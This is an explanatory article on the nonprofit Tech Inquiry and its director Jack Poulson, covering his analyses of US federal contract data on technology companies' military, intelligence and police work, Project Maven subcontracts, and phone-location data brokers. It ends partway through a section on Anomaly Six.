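# Tech Inquiry's investigations of defense-technology companies, AI contractors and surveillance vendors

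## The founding of Tech Inquiry and its 2020 ranking of military technology contractors

Tech Inquiry is a small American nonprofit that traces what technology companies sell to militaries, intelligence agencies and police forces. It publishes reports and runs a searchable database of government contracts and lobbying filings. The database includes contracting records from more than 30 countries allied with the United States, according to *Surveilling the Surveillance Industry*, the Disruption Institute's research profile of Tech Inquiry's director, the mathematician Jack Poulson. Poulson works mainly from public government records, but also uses freedom-of-information requests, leaked documents and visits to trade events. Since 2023 he has also written a newsletter, All-Source Intelligence, which he describes as independent journalism and keeps separate from the nonprofit.

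Poulson taught at Georgia Tech and Stanford, then spent two years at Google working on recommendation systems. In 2018 the press revealed that Google had quietly worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon program to apply AI to drone imagery, and Project Dragonfly, a version of its search engine built to meet the Chinese government's censorship and surveillance demands. In an interview with Racket News, *Forget Bellingcat. Meet a Real "Open Source" Watchdog*, Poulson said that staff who could read the source code had found the phrase "human rights" on what looked like a list of searches to censor, and that managers would not explain it. He sent a conditional letter of resignation, which got him a meeting with Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work. By Poulson's account, Dean did not dispute that Google might hand over information on Chinese citizens who searched for the phrase. Poulson resigned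 the next day.

In 2019 he attended a closed discussion at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, where military and intelligence officials, including a four-star general, asked him why tech workers should have any right to refuse military work. He immediately began filing requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) for contracts between technology companies and the Pentagon's new "defense innovation" offices. The responses were late and heavily redacted, or never arrived, so he turned to the government's bulk contract data, at first just to learn how to write better requests.

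Poulson (2020) wrote in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* that Tech Inquiry could not afford the $500 a month needed to host the full federal contract database online. He kept the full copy on a workstation and put extracts on the website. He paid for the report himself. He took outside sponsors for a later study of cloud contracts, but this turned out badly, and he told Racket News that he had since moved to work he could do on a "shoe-string budget".

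### How to read a federal contract record

A prime award is a contract signed directly between an agency and a company. If the prime contractor pays another company to do part of the work, that payment is a subaward, or subcontract. Companies also sell to agencies less visibly, through resellers. Dell, for example, sells Microsoft licenses to the Army. The contract record lists Dell as the vendor and mentions Microsoft only in the free-text description, if at all.

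The Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS) was long the main public record of prime awards. USASpending, the government's public spending website, copies FPDS data about a day later and adds subawards. But it omits Other Transaction Agreements, which fall outside the normal purchasing rules and which the Pentagon often uses for military AI. Neither source includes classified contracts.

Even a complete record leaves open how much a contract is worth. Poulson's worked example was JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, under which the Pentagon meant to buy cloud computing from a single company. The record of October 25, 2019 names Microsoft as the winner among seven offers. It gives an obligated amount, the money legally committed so far, of $0. It gives a ceiling, the most that the Pentagon could spend if it used every option, of $10 billion. Between them lies a third measure,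 the current value, which counts the base contract plus the options already exercised. In a consistent record the three should satisfy

$$\text{obligated} \le \text{current} \le \text{ceiling}.$$

One order placed under JEDI shows $1 million on all three measures. That fits the guaranteed minimum of $1 million over two years given by Dana Deasy, then the Pentagon's chief information officer. A newspaper could thus accurately report that Microsoft had won a contract worth up to $10 billion, even though the Pentagon had guaranteed it only $1 million. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon.

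### The 2020 ranking

Tech Inquiry published its report on July 7, 2020. It covered about four and a half years of awards, starting with those signed or modified at the beginning of 2016. The Independent's *New report alleges deep co-operation between Microsoft, Google, Amazon and US military* put the number at over 30 million contracts. Most of the work went into resolving company names, because FPDS spells Microsoft several ways, and companies merge and split faster than their identification numbers change. In the extreme case, the contractor SAIC spun off a division in 2013, gave it the SAIC name and renamed itself Leidos, so Poulson needed a list of more than 60 identification numbers to tell which company each "SAIC" record referred to. In all, he wrote over 9,000 corrections of company names and mapped more than 5,000 links between parents and subsidiaries.

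He then ranked the vendors at each agency three times, by obligated amount, current value and ceiling, and kept each company's best rank. IBM came 2nd at Customs and Border Protection by obligated amount, 3rd by current value and 19th by ceiling, so he scored it 2nd. He used ranks instead of dollar totals because, he argued, FPDS has too many errors and no single measure of value is reliable. For example, a few records show nothing obligated and a ceiling of almost exactly one trillion dollars.

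This protects the ranking from some bad data, but it has considerable drawbacks. Taking the best of three always favors the company, and it compares one firm's committed money with another firm's theoretical maximum. The worst example is Microsoft's rank of 2nd at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks. That rank was due entirely to the JEDI contract, which had no money obligated. Poulson pointed this out himself, but a reader who goes straight to the table would miss it. Ranks also hide differences in scale. Ranking 50th at the Army may represent more money than ranking 5th at a small agency, and a joint award from the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, raises a company much further on DARPA's list because DARPA's budget is much smaller.

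With those cautions, HP and its offshoots led the ranking. They placed in the top ten at 8 of the 26 agencies, nearly always through Perspecta, a government-services company descended from HP. The consulting firms Deloitte and Accenture outranked almost every technology company except HP and IBM. Microsoft, Dell, AT&T and Verizon also ranked high. Poulson judged that, among the large consumer companies, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter were staying out of major military and police contracts. Facebook and Twitter still sold advertising to the State Department and to the agency that runs US government broadcasting abroad.

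Amazon appeared to be a minor contractor when only direct contracts were counted. To account for sales through resellers, Poulson searched the award descriptions for product names such as "azure" or "govcloud" and removed false matches by hand, which left 6,860 awards for Microsoft, 477 for Amazon and 384 for Google. He then estimated what share of each award reached the company and ranked the companies again. Amazon rose sharply because nearly all its cloud sales to the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments went through firms such as Four Points Technology and ECS Federal.

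The report and the press called these awards "subcontracts", which is misleading because they are prime awards to intermediaries, with descriptions that mention a technology company. Most are routine purchases; 6,417 of Microsoft's 6,860, for example, had nothing to do with the cloud. The search could also find only awards whose descriptions mentioned the company. In a Marketplace interview, *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (2020), Poulson noted that Google had worked on Maven under ECS Federal and that the procurement records did not mention Google. His method therefore missed the contract that had started the dispute, even though it caught purchases of Google's office software. Finding such work requires actual subaward data, which he took up next.

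Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance towers, were "modest players" in the ranking. Palantir's best rank was 14th, at Special Operations Command. Anduril's was 49th, at DARPA, although it already held a border-tower contract worth up to $250 million. Including resellers barely changed Palantir's rank and left Anduril's the same. Poulson told Marketplace that the two companies were getting disproportionate attention while "bigger, quieter players" took most of the money.

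This finding has aged the most. The US Army announced an enterprise agreement with Palantir in August 2025 with a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years, and one with Anduril in March 2026 with a ceiling of $20 billion. Either would put its holder at or near the top of the Army's vendors under the 2020 method, which counts ceilings. But the Army commits funds only as it places orders, and both agreements consolidate existing contracts, so part of each ceiling replaces business the companies already had. Neither firm could reasonably be called a modest player now, but the ceilings don't show how far they have closed the gap with the older giants in money actually committed.

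### Was there a divide?

Poulson wrote the report to counter the charge that the divide between Silicon Valley and Washington threatened national security. In 2018, after protests by its staff, Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract, and it published principles that ruled out building weapons. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff criticized the company, and the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, called its behavior "seemingly treasonous". The political scientist Amy Zegart made the case more carefully in an Atlantic article. CISAC, Stanford's security-studies center, carries the article's opening as *The divide between Silicon Valley and Washington is a national-security threat*.

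Poulson, a member of the Tech Workers Coalition, was not a neutral observer. *The Tech Companies Building Weapons for War*, his piece for the coalition's newsletter, argued that no "systemic divide" existed and that executives and officials were using anecdotes about one to stop workers from questioning their assignments. His evidence is clearly enough to rebut the strong version of the charge, that the industry had abandoned Washington, since Microsoft, IBM, Dell and Amazon were selling to the military throughout.

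The ranking does not address most of what his opponents were arguing. Zegart was writing about a difference in outlook. Policymakers of both parties saw China as a rival, while technology leaders were more likely to see it as a supplier or a market. A ranking of vendors does not measure this difference, since a company can sell Windows to the Army and hold either view. In 2018 the Pentagon feared losing custom AI built by the best engineers, and a count made up largely of software licenses cannot show whether the Pentagon was getting any.

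Google's own record is mixed. It gave up Maven work that the Pentagon badly wanted, and in October 2018 it also dropped out of the JEDI competition. Poulson read the JEDI exit as face-saving, because Google lacked the required security certifications and Amazon or Microsoft was nearly certain to win. That is plausible, but it is a guess about motive. He had firmer evidence that the Maven withdrawal was narrow. In an internal email reported by The Intercept, Google's Kent Walker explained that the company would keep supplying another Maven contractor with ordinary cloud computing.

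He also pointed to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had chaired two Pentagon-linked advisory bodies, the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on AI, since they began. In the spring of 2020, Google Cloud hired the Defense Innovation Board's executive director. About two weeks later, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, gave Google Cloud a contract. Schmidt's posts show that someone with a large stake in Google had influence at the Pentagon, but they do not show that Google was building anything for it. The timing of the hire and the contract does not establish that one led to the other.

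Reviewers with a professional interest in procurement drew a different conclusion from the same numbers. Breaking Defense's *Silicon Valley Giants — Not Start-Ups — Dominate DoD Tech $$* took the dominance of HP, IBM and Microsoft as a sign that the Pentagon was failing to buy from the small firms it said it wanted. Peter Dixon, who runs a company that guides start-ups through military purchasing, told the site that even suitable products rarely get from prototype to use. On this reading, there was a divide between the Pentagon's purchasing offices and young companies.

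Acquisition Talk's *Is there really a Silicon Valley/Military divide?* made the sharpest criticism of the report, saying it had "asked all the wrong questions". The report gave no dollar totals or shares of company revenue, and the blog thought the divide was more about economics than patriotism. Its quick search of USASpending found $16 million for Amazon in fiscal 2020. Federal obligations to Microsoft in 2019 were less than half of one percent of the company's sales. The blog argued that few companies will put up with the difficulties of government contracting for such a small share of their revenue. The search was crude, as the blog partly admitted, because it missed intelligence contracts and would have missed sales through resellers. The argument still holds with better figures, though. Poulson later estimated Microsoft's federal business since 2018 at $13.5 billion, which is under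 2 percent of the company's revenue of about $745 billion over fiscal 2018 to 2022.

Later events have supported Poulson's view of where the industry was heading. Any divide over cloud computing that may have existed in 2018 had closed within four years. In November 2021, Google Cloud's chief executive said the company would "proudly" work with the Pentagon. In December 2022, Google became one of four companies to share JEDI's successor, a contract worth up to $9 billion (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*).

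### The $28 billion estimate

Other groups soon began to build on the database. A 2021 campaign report used it to argue that large technology companies had made billions from the "war on terror", but cautioned that its figures were "very likely an underrepresentation" (quoted in South China Morning Post, *Tech giants like Google, Amazon made billions through US military contracts*). Tech Inquiry produced its own dollar totals in September 2022. Poulson (2022), in *Militaries, Intelligence Agencies, and Law Enforcement Dominate U.S. and U.K. Government Purchasing*, put US federal awards since 2018 at $13.5 billion for Microsoft, $10.2 billion for Amazon and $4.26 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, or $28.0 billion in all.

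He had good reason to look beyond USASpending, the official site. In August 2022 it listed a total of $92.3 million for Amazon, although a published bid dispute had revealed that the company held a classified National Security Agency contract with a $10 billion ceiling. But filling such gaps took guesswork, and four programs account for most of the resulting total.

| Program | What was public in 2022 | Counted for the three companies |
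|---|---|---|
| JWCC, the Pentagon cloud contract that replaced JEDI | $9 billion ceiling, not yet awarded | $6.75 billion |
| C2E, the intelligence agencies' cloud contract | "Tens of billions" over 15 years, by a CIA estimate | $6 billion |
| WILDANDSTORMY, the National Security Agency's cloud contract with Amazon | $10 billion ceiling, $482 million bid | $5.24 billion |
| IVAS, the Army's augmented-reality goggles from Microsoft | $22 billion ceiling, $397 million obligated | $5 billion |

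These come to about $23 billion of the $28 billion. For both JWCC and C2E, Poulson split an assumed total evenly among the vendors, and Alphabet's two shares make up nearly all of its figure. He thought the Army would most likely spend less on the goggles than the $5 billion he entered. Poulson disclosed all of this and called his estimates volatile. The $28 billion is therefore a forecast of what the contracts might eventually bring in, not money the government had committed or paid.

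JWCC orders have so far fallen short of the forecast. The market-research firm TBR, in its *U.S. Federal Cloud Ecosystem Report*, counted roughly $2 billion in orders across all four vendors by early 2025, with the largest going to Oracle, which is not one of Poulson's three companies. The total has also been repeated without its caveats. González (2024), in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, described it in summary as money that the three companies "were awarded".

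Another much-quoted figure from the study, that more than 98 percent of the three companies' federal awards came from military, intelligence or law-enforcement agencies, is correct only for direct awards. Poulson also estimated that $1.72 billion in Microsoft products were sold through intermediaries, and only about half of that went to such agencies (the largest buyer was Veterans Affairs). Including the resold licenses brings the share closer to 96 percent.

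Poulson says both of the study's sponsors demanded cuts. UNI Global Union, an international federation of labor unions, commissioned it with support from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation tied to Germany's Social Democratic Party. In the summer of 2022, Microsoft promised the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a UNI member, that it would not oppose union drives at Activision, the games company it was buying. According to The Intercept (2022), a UNI official then told Tech Inquiry that the federation could not be associated with the paper, and that he would lose his job if it appeared under UNI's name. He also pointed to a contract clause that made the findings confidential and UNI's property.

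UNI disputed this. Its spokesman said that the official had not made the decision or spoken for the organization, and that UNI had dropped the paper because it did not help the federation's campaign to hold Amazon accountable. Both UNI and CWA said that CWA had not known about the report. The Intercept, to which Poulson contributed, corrected its article a day after publication to say that the official had claimed to act on CWA's behalf but had not said that CWA instructed him. In a later, less precise account in Racket News, Poulson attributes the demand to an "affiliate" of CWA, although CWA belongs to UNI.

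Poulson told Racket News that the German foundation's Washington and Israel offices wanted him to remove all discussion of Nimbus. Nimbus is the Israeli government's cloud contract with Google and Amazon, worth about $1.2 billion, and the Israeli military can use its services. The Intercept's article names the foundation as a backer but reports no such demand and quotes nobody from it, so the claim rests on Poulson's word. He kept the Microsoft and Nimbus material in the published study. A member of his board from the labor movement resigned in anger at the publicity.

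## Subcontracts behind Anduril, Palantir and Project Maven, 2020 to 2023

After its 2020 ranking missed Google's work on Project Maven, Tech Inquiry spent the next few years looking for sales made through other contractors. It filed FOIA requests for the paperwork behind resellers' contracts and added the subawards listed on USASpending to its database. In the Tech Inquiry report *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)*, Poulson (2021) called subcontracting data "by far" the most interesting source of leads he had found. "Publicly available information" is the government's term for data that it can collect openly or buy, such as social-media posts and, in some uses, phone locations.

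US Special Operations Command committed about $1.6 million to a subsidiary of the British arms company BAE Systems for "autonomy enabled" surveillance. Of that, $235,000 went to smileML, a start-up whose software is meant to read emotions from faces. smileML does not appear in the prime award, so the 2020 search for product names would have missed the subcontract.

Most subaward descriptions are a line or two long, and many are full of unexplained abbreviations. Poulson therefore reads all the descriptions under one contract together, compares them with what each company sells, and searches the rest of the database for terms he does not know. For example, GATR received $1.9 million to "integrate cloud-ready version of the Maven appliances into SC2S". The description of an unrelated subaward for F-22 fighter software identified SC2S as Amazon's cloud region for secret data, so GATR's job was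 to get Maven running on Amazon's classified cloud. This inference is very safe because it depends only on what an abbreviation means. Other inferences in the report depend on which companies appear side by side, and those need more care.

### Google, ThunderCat and the border towers

In the best-known case from this period, Tech Inquiry used a FOIA request to obtain a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) contract for Google Cloud. CBP had accepted the proposal in August 2020, buying the service through ThunderCat Technology, a reseller in Virginia, and The Intercept reported on the contract that October. According to the statement of work, CBP's innovation team would use Google's platform for language processing, translation and "Andril image camera and any other future looking project for CBP". CBP confirmed that "Andril" meant Anduril, whose surveillance towers along the Mexican border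 automatically flag people and vehicles.

The documents did not show what Google's software would do with Anduril's images. Google sells image recognition that can detect people and cars, but Anduril's own software, Lattice, already did something similar. Google declined to comment, and Anduril and ThunderCat did not reply. Poulson told The Intercept that Google was "comfortable with Anduril and CBP surveilling migrants through their Cloud AI". A year later, in *Easy as PAI*, he wrote that the statement of work included a commitment to use Google's AI on thermal images from the towers. This is more definite than the sentence The Intercept published, which lists an "image camera" among possible projects.

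Nine days after the article, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told a staff meeting that Google had no projects connected with enforcing immigration law at the Mexican border. Google confirmed the transcript to CNBC, whose report is excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian tells employees it isn't helping with virtual border wall*. Kurian acknowledged that the statement of work listed many programs, but said CBP had assured Google that it was not testing the company's products for border enforcement. His denial relied on CBP's word and did not explain why CBP had named Anduril in the document. No public evidence from 2020 shows that CBP acted on the intention shown in the contract.

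In April 2025, The Intercept's *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* described a much more concrete CBP plan to add machine learning to 50 older towers with up to 100 cameras near Tucson, Arizona. IBM and a smaller company, Equitus, would supply the software that detects people and vehicles. Google's cloud would host the Equitus program and receive key frames and metadata from the video, starting with 100 simultaneous streams.

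Jim Kelly of Google Public Sector replied that "Google Cloud is not on the contract" and that customers can buy its standard computing services much as they use a mobile network. The Intercept took this to mean that CBP was buying through a reseller. It reasonably objected that a cloud service, unlike hardware, needs a continuing connection to Google, which Google could cut off. Kelly also did not deny that Google's servers would process the video, and Google did not address Kurian's earlier statement. But these towers came from the Israeli company Elbit, not Anduril, and the plan dates from years later. The plan shows that Google's assurance no longer describes its business at the border, but not that the assurance was false when Kurian gave it.

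### Anduril and the armed robot

*Easy as PAI* also found Anduril in a contract that the press had apparently not noticed. The Navy had hired a joint venture led by ManTech, a large government contractor, to do rapid prototyping for the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, which tries out new equipment. ManTech's partners in the venture were not public, but its subcontractors were:

- Anduril received $1.8 million, the largest subaward, in November 2018 for "Deployment and evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Hardware".
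- Pratt & Miller received $0.99 million between March and October 2020 for "EMAV Transportation and Repairs". The EMAV is a tracked robotic vehicle that often carries a machine gun and a missile launcher.
- Ghost Robotics received $0.28 million in August 2019 for a pilot program with its Vision 60 robot dog. (Poulson's text calls this the second-largest subaward, but his own table puts it fourth.)

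Smaller payments went to makers of laser sensors, satellite-communication kits and a system for deceiving enemy radio operators. The list suggests a laboratory experimenting with robots that can move, sense and possibly fight with little human control. Poulson noted that in 2018 Anduril received favorable coverage for a robotic firefighting tank built with a former host of the television show MythBusters. He thought its place on a contract alongside the EMAV deserved as much attention.

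He also conceded that "we do not have enough evidence to conclude that Anduril was directly involved" with the armed vehicle. This is the right reading, and the same caution applies to much of the report. A subaward record can show how much a company received under a contract, when, and what purpose the contractor reported. It can also show that one office was interested in several technologies at once, but not that two subcontractors worked together or that one's product went into the other's, because a broad prototyping contract is a convenient way to buy unrelated things. A connection between Anduril and the EMAV is even less likely because Anduril's payment came 16 months before Pratt & Miller's first.

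The report's summary is less careful. It describes Anduril as subcontracting "in a contract involving a lethal autonomous tank", which is literally true but will give many readers an impression that the body of the report disclaims. The word "autonomous" is also questionable here, because the gun and launcher belong to a separate, remotely operated weapon station.

A statement of work or a delivery record could establish what Anduril supplied. ManTech, Anduril and Ghost Robotics did not answer Poulson's questions, though a publicist for Anduril asked him many questions about the report's thesis. Pratt & Miller referred him to a sales representative and then did not comment.

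### Project Maven after Google

The evidence is much better for Project Maven. Poulson used subawards that named Maven to tie it to three prime contracts held by ECS Federal, the contractor Google had worked under. The contracts were code-named Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche. Kubera, which began in September 2018, paid for the "Maven appliances" that GATR worked on. Pavement, whose public record later disappeared, included $1 million for another company to support Maven's work on high-altitude imagery and captured enemy documents. Under Avalanche, a contractor was to try to connect Maven to Minotaur, a Navy surveillance system that the Coast Guard also uses.

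In January 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general backed up two of the three connections in a redacted report on Maven contracts issued between September 2018 and February 2020. Poulson (2022), in *Data Fusion, "Publicly Available Information", and Project Maven*, noted that the report listed Pavement, Kubera and a third ECS contract, Bronze. Tech Inquiry had missed Bronze. Avalanche began too late for the report to cover, so the evidence for its connection to Maven still comes from the subaward descriptions.

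Poulson added up what each subcontractor received across Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche. These were the largest, along with some smaller ones that matter to the argument:

| Subcontractor | Amount | Work described |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $31.6 million | Machine learning for drone video, including footage of very wide areas |
| Clarifai | $25.2 million | Facial recognition, video analysis, satellite imagery |
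| Palantir | $24.2 million | Software licenses |
| Amazon Web Services | $19.2 million | Detecting and tracking objects in video; forecasting for COVID-19 relief |
| General Atomics | $12.4 million | A "smart sensor" that runs AI on the device |
| Maxar | $11.7 million | Algorithms for high-altitude and radar images |
| Scale AI | $5.6 million | Tools for labeling objects in video |
| Carahsoft, a reseller | $4.8 million | Object detection, language processing, software licenses |
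| Rebellion Defense | $1.3 million | Radar-image labeling, captured enemy documents |

Microsoft and Amazon together received about $51 million for work on Project Maven, which Google had left under pressure from its staff. Google's withdrawal did not stop other large technology companies from working on Maven, though the figures don't show whether it delayed the program or made it more expensive. Some of the money went to peaceful uses, such as the start-up CrowdAI's development of wildfire detection. Forbes published two articles based on a draft of Tech Inquiry's report.

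The work went surprisingly far beyond drone video. Clarifai's tasks included "Development of Facial Recognition" and a filter for explicit material in captured files and public data. Poulson stressed that one company was analyzing satellite images, drone footage and publicly available information, partly with facial recognition. However, the descriptions list these as separate jobs and do not specify whose faces the software was meant to recognize or whether anyone used it. The only description for five other companies was "examine data and develop algorithms", so the method largely fails for them, and Poulson had to guess at their work from their other products. Microsoft, Clarifai, Palantir, Amazon and ECS did not respond to him, and Primer, a language-analysis company, declined to comment.

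Google is missing from the list, although the Pentagon had confirmed to The New York Times that the company worked under ECS. Poulson suggested that Google's subaward was undisclosed or that Google had worked under Carahsoft, which resells its products. The Carahsoft explanation is reasonable in principle, because contractors report only the companies they pay directly. But Carahsoft's payments started in May 2020, and the oldest of the three contracts started in September 2018, months after the press had exposed Google's role. Google's original work must have come under an earlier award, which is probably why it does not appear. Anduril is also absent, even though The Intercept had reported that it won its own Maven contract. The table is a good guide to who worked under ECS on these contracts, but it omits some of Maven's suppliers.

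Rebellion Defense drew attention because of its backer, Eric Schmidt. It received $600,000 in January 2021 to make radar images from MQ-9 drones easier to label, and $700,000 that March to speed up the processing of captured documents. Schmidt no longer chaired the Defense Innovation Board by then, but he still led the National Security Commission on AI. This was a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, since he was advising the government on military AI while invested in a company selling it. The sums are small, though, and the records contain no sign that he influenced either payment. Rebellion did not respond to Poulson.

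He also included a Booz Allen Hamilton contract because one of its subawards mentioned "Maven AI frameworks", though most of the contract concerned a different Army intelligence system. One subcontractor, the social-media company New Knowledge, received about $600,000 starting two months after The New York Times reported that the company had faked Russian support for a candidate in an Alabama Senate race. The payment is well documented, but there is little basis for calling it Maven work.

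### Palantir's larger contract, and what Maven became

Palantir's biggest payment in the report, $72.5 million in December 2019, came from two other Army contracts with ECS. The contracts were for the Secure Unclassified Network, a platform on which agencies can share data, and for an "enclave" within it for publicly available information. The payment was three times Palantir's Maven total and about five times what the ten social-media and phone-location companies on the contracts received combined. Its description was again "examine data and develop algorithms".

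The link with Maven is fairly loose. ECS ran both projects, and Clarifai's Maven work included analyzing satellite images on the same network. Poulson traced the projects back further to Project CICERO, an intelligence contract that ECS's subsidiary had held with Special Operations Command since 2013, because they shared a contractor and a social-media analysis company had worked on both CICERO and the network. (Another CICERO subcontractor later renamed itself Equitus, the firm that CBP chose for its Arizona towers.) These connections make it plausible that the military wanted to combine social-media data with overhead imagery, but they do not establish that Palantir's $72.5 million paid for that.

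Palantir, which ranked third on Tech Inquiry's list, has since expanded its role in Maven from licenses to the program's central system. In May 2024 it won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System, its targeting and data platform, to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling above $1 billion in 2025, and in March 2026 ordered that Maven become a permanent program with its own budget line. Officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that the number of users had doubled since January, to over 100,000, and that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, but they did not say how many of those targets the software had found. In October the Marine Corps opened the system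 to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

### Palantir and the watchdogs

Another subaward in *Easy as PAI* led Tech Inquiry to examine nonprofits that investigate companies. In October 2020, the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS) received $250,000 for "Bulk Datasets" under a Defense Intelligence Agency contract on which the phone-location broker X-Mode was also a subcontractor. Newspapers often cite C4ADS, a research group in Washington that uses corporate and shipping records to trace sanctions evasion and forced labor.

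C4ADS told Poulson that confidentiality terms prevented it from describing the sale, that it was proud of its work, and that it had never done business with X-Mode. Poulson had not claimed that it had. He was concerned that reporters might come to depend on data and software from intelligence contractors. C4ADS openly said it used Palantir's software, and it had worked with BuzzFeed News on a Pulitzer-winning investigation of detention camps in Xinjiang.

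BuzzFeed News replied that its own staff had done the data analysis with ordinary tools such as Google Earth and LibreOffice, and that C4ADS had used paid databases of Chinese records to look up businesses registered at the camps. That resolves the concern about Palantir in this instance, and Poulson said he was not disputing the reporting. A New York Times journalist who had quoted C4ADS on North Korean oil did not reply. Zack Kopplin of the Government Accountability Project, who had shared shipping documents with C4ADS, had no comment.

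Tech Inquiry's March 2023 report *How Watchdogs are Silenced* (Poulson, 2023) found that about 89 percent of C4ADS's revenue in 2021 came directly from the federal government, and that C4ADS's executive director had called the organization a "beta test-bed" for Palantir. Amnesty International had criticized Palantir's human-rights record, but in June 2021 it announced C4ADS as a partner in its Corporate Crimes Hub. Tech Inquiry began asking Amnesty about the partnership in March 2022 and got an on-the-record statement only a year later, after writing to Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard.

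Amnesty said it learned of the Palantir relationship in March 2022, reviewed C4ADS's involvement and ended that involvement in April. The statement did not credit Tech Inquiry, but the timing leaves little doubt that Tech Inquiry's questions prompted the review. This was the clearest effect of any of these early investigations. Poulson's harsher claim that C4ADS is in effect Palantir's think tank is less well supported. C4ADS tested Palantir's software and some of its staff moved to the company, but its money came overwhelmingly from the U.S. government, and Poulson gave no example of a C4ADS finding that Palantir had shaped.

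The rest of the report took on other watchdogs, mostly over facial recognition and donors:

- Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto that exposes spyware, had used facial recognition to identify people at the January 6 riot. Its director called this "one-off" and would not name the software.
- Bellingcat, which investigates from online sources, had used a Russian face-search service. Its research director, Aric Toler, said that many others did the same, and that Bellingcat had turned down an offer from Clearview AI partly because that company sells to police.
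- The Electronic Privacy Information Center would not say whether a million-dollar cryptocurrency gift came from a board member, citing its donors' privacy.
- The news program Democracy Now! did not acknowledge more than a year of questions about Rob Glaser. His foundation helps fund the program, and his company, RealNetworks, had received about $3.5 million from the Air Force, including for facial recognition on drones.

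The questions were fair because these organizations ask others for the same kind of disclosure. Still, silence is poor evidence of a cover-up, and Democracy Now! thanks Glaser's foundation in its credits.

Poulson applied the same test to Tech Inquiry. He wrote that its largest funding, roughly $50,000, was for the cloud study that ended in the dispute with UNI. He said he had hours of recordings to support his account of it. He also disclosed that Liz O'Sullivan, a former board member, had joined after exposing Clarifai's military drone work while working there. She later co-founded Arthur AI, which took a contract with the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

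## Sellers of location data, social-media monitoring and facial recognition, 2021 to 2025

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) contract that led Tech Inquiry to C4ADS also paid for the locations of people's phones. Intelligence agencies can buy this data because apps collect it for advertisers. Many apps contain software development kits, ready-made blocks of code that add a feature or bring in advertising revenue. Once a user gives the app access to the phone's location, the kit can send the coordinates to the company that made the kit. Locations also leak through advertising auctions. An app with an empty ad slot sends bidders a description of the phone, often including its location, and even losing bidders can keep that description. Data brokers buy both kinds of record and resell them to marketers and government contractors.

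The records are easy to match to a person when a phone spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office. Even so, companies often call them anonymous because they carry an advertising identifier instead of a name. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. The DIA says the ruling does not cover data it buys. It told Congress in January 2021 that it had searched such data for Americans' movements five times in two and a half years.

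The DIA project was called DEMOS, short for Dynamic Exploitation Modeling for Operational Systems. The prime contractor, Systems & Technology Research, paid the companies below, according to subawards that Poulson compiled in the Tech Inquiry report *Easy as PAI*.

| Subcontractor | Amount | Date | Purpose reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Solutions Group, a BigBear.ai subsidiary | $3.39 million | May 2019 | "Provide technical services" |
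| Black Cape | $1.17 million | July 2019 | "Provide technical services" |
| Premise Data | $0.27 million | April 2020 | "Procurement of historical data" |
| C4ADS | $0.25 million | October 2020 | "Bulk Datasets" |
| Outlogic, then called X-Mode | $0.20 million | November 2019 to May 2020 | "Provide Data for Program" |

BigBear's subsidiary and Black Cape, which both combine data from many sources, received 86 percent of the money. The phone locations cost the least. The descriptions don't specify what the DIA wanted to model or whose phones were in the data.

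X-Mode had collected the locations of people using Muslim Pro, a popular prayer app, without their meaningful consent. The news site Motherboard exposed this in November 2020, after every payment in the table, so the DIA did not buy the data after the scandal broke. Poulson's timeline wrongly dates the story to March 2020, before X-Mode's second payment. An executive at Outlogic's owner, Digital Envoy, told Poulson that Outlogic was not a subcontractor. The executive believed the contract "was canceled around a year ago", which indirectly confirms that there had been one. Premise, BigBear and Black Cape did not reply. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission barred Outlogic from selling data on visits to sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship.

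Another contract in the report gives a better idea of how the military hoped to use such purchases. Under a $769 million Air Force award to Alion Science and Technology, Creative Radicals, a small company, received $6.6 million to support the Army's 1st Information Operations Command. The company was to find "adversary targets of interest" using satellites, publicly available information and "commercially available sensor data", and to study people's "pattern of life" (their routines). Venntel, a location broker, received $57,000 under the same award for a "Commercial Data Subscription". Poulson inferred that the sensor data included Venntel's locations. This is plausible, since phone locations are an obvious way to study routines, but no description connects the two payments.

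### What Anomaly Six showed Zignal Labs

Leaked recordings of a sales presentation gave Tech Inquiry a much closer look at what a location broker's product can do than subaward records provide. *American Phone-Tracking Firm Demo’d Surveillance Powers by Spying on CIA and NSA* (2022), The Intercept's joint investigation with Tech Inquiry, drew on the recordings. The presenter was Anomaly Six, a company founded in Virginia in 2018 by two former military intelligence officers. It was pitching a partnership to Zignal Labs, which monitors social media and had access to Twitter's "firehose", the full stream of public tweets. Anomaly Six said the partnership could let Zignal's customers learn who had sent a tweet, from where, and where that person went next.

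The salesman, Brendon Clark, drew boxes on a satellite map around the headquarters of the National Security Agency and the CIA. The software displayed 183 phones that had visited both. He picked one and followed it around the United States, to an airfield and training center in Jordan, and back to a house, which he brought up in Google Street View. A button labeled "Regularity" showed where a phone's owner probably lived and worked. Clark said a foreign spy would now have "183 start points".

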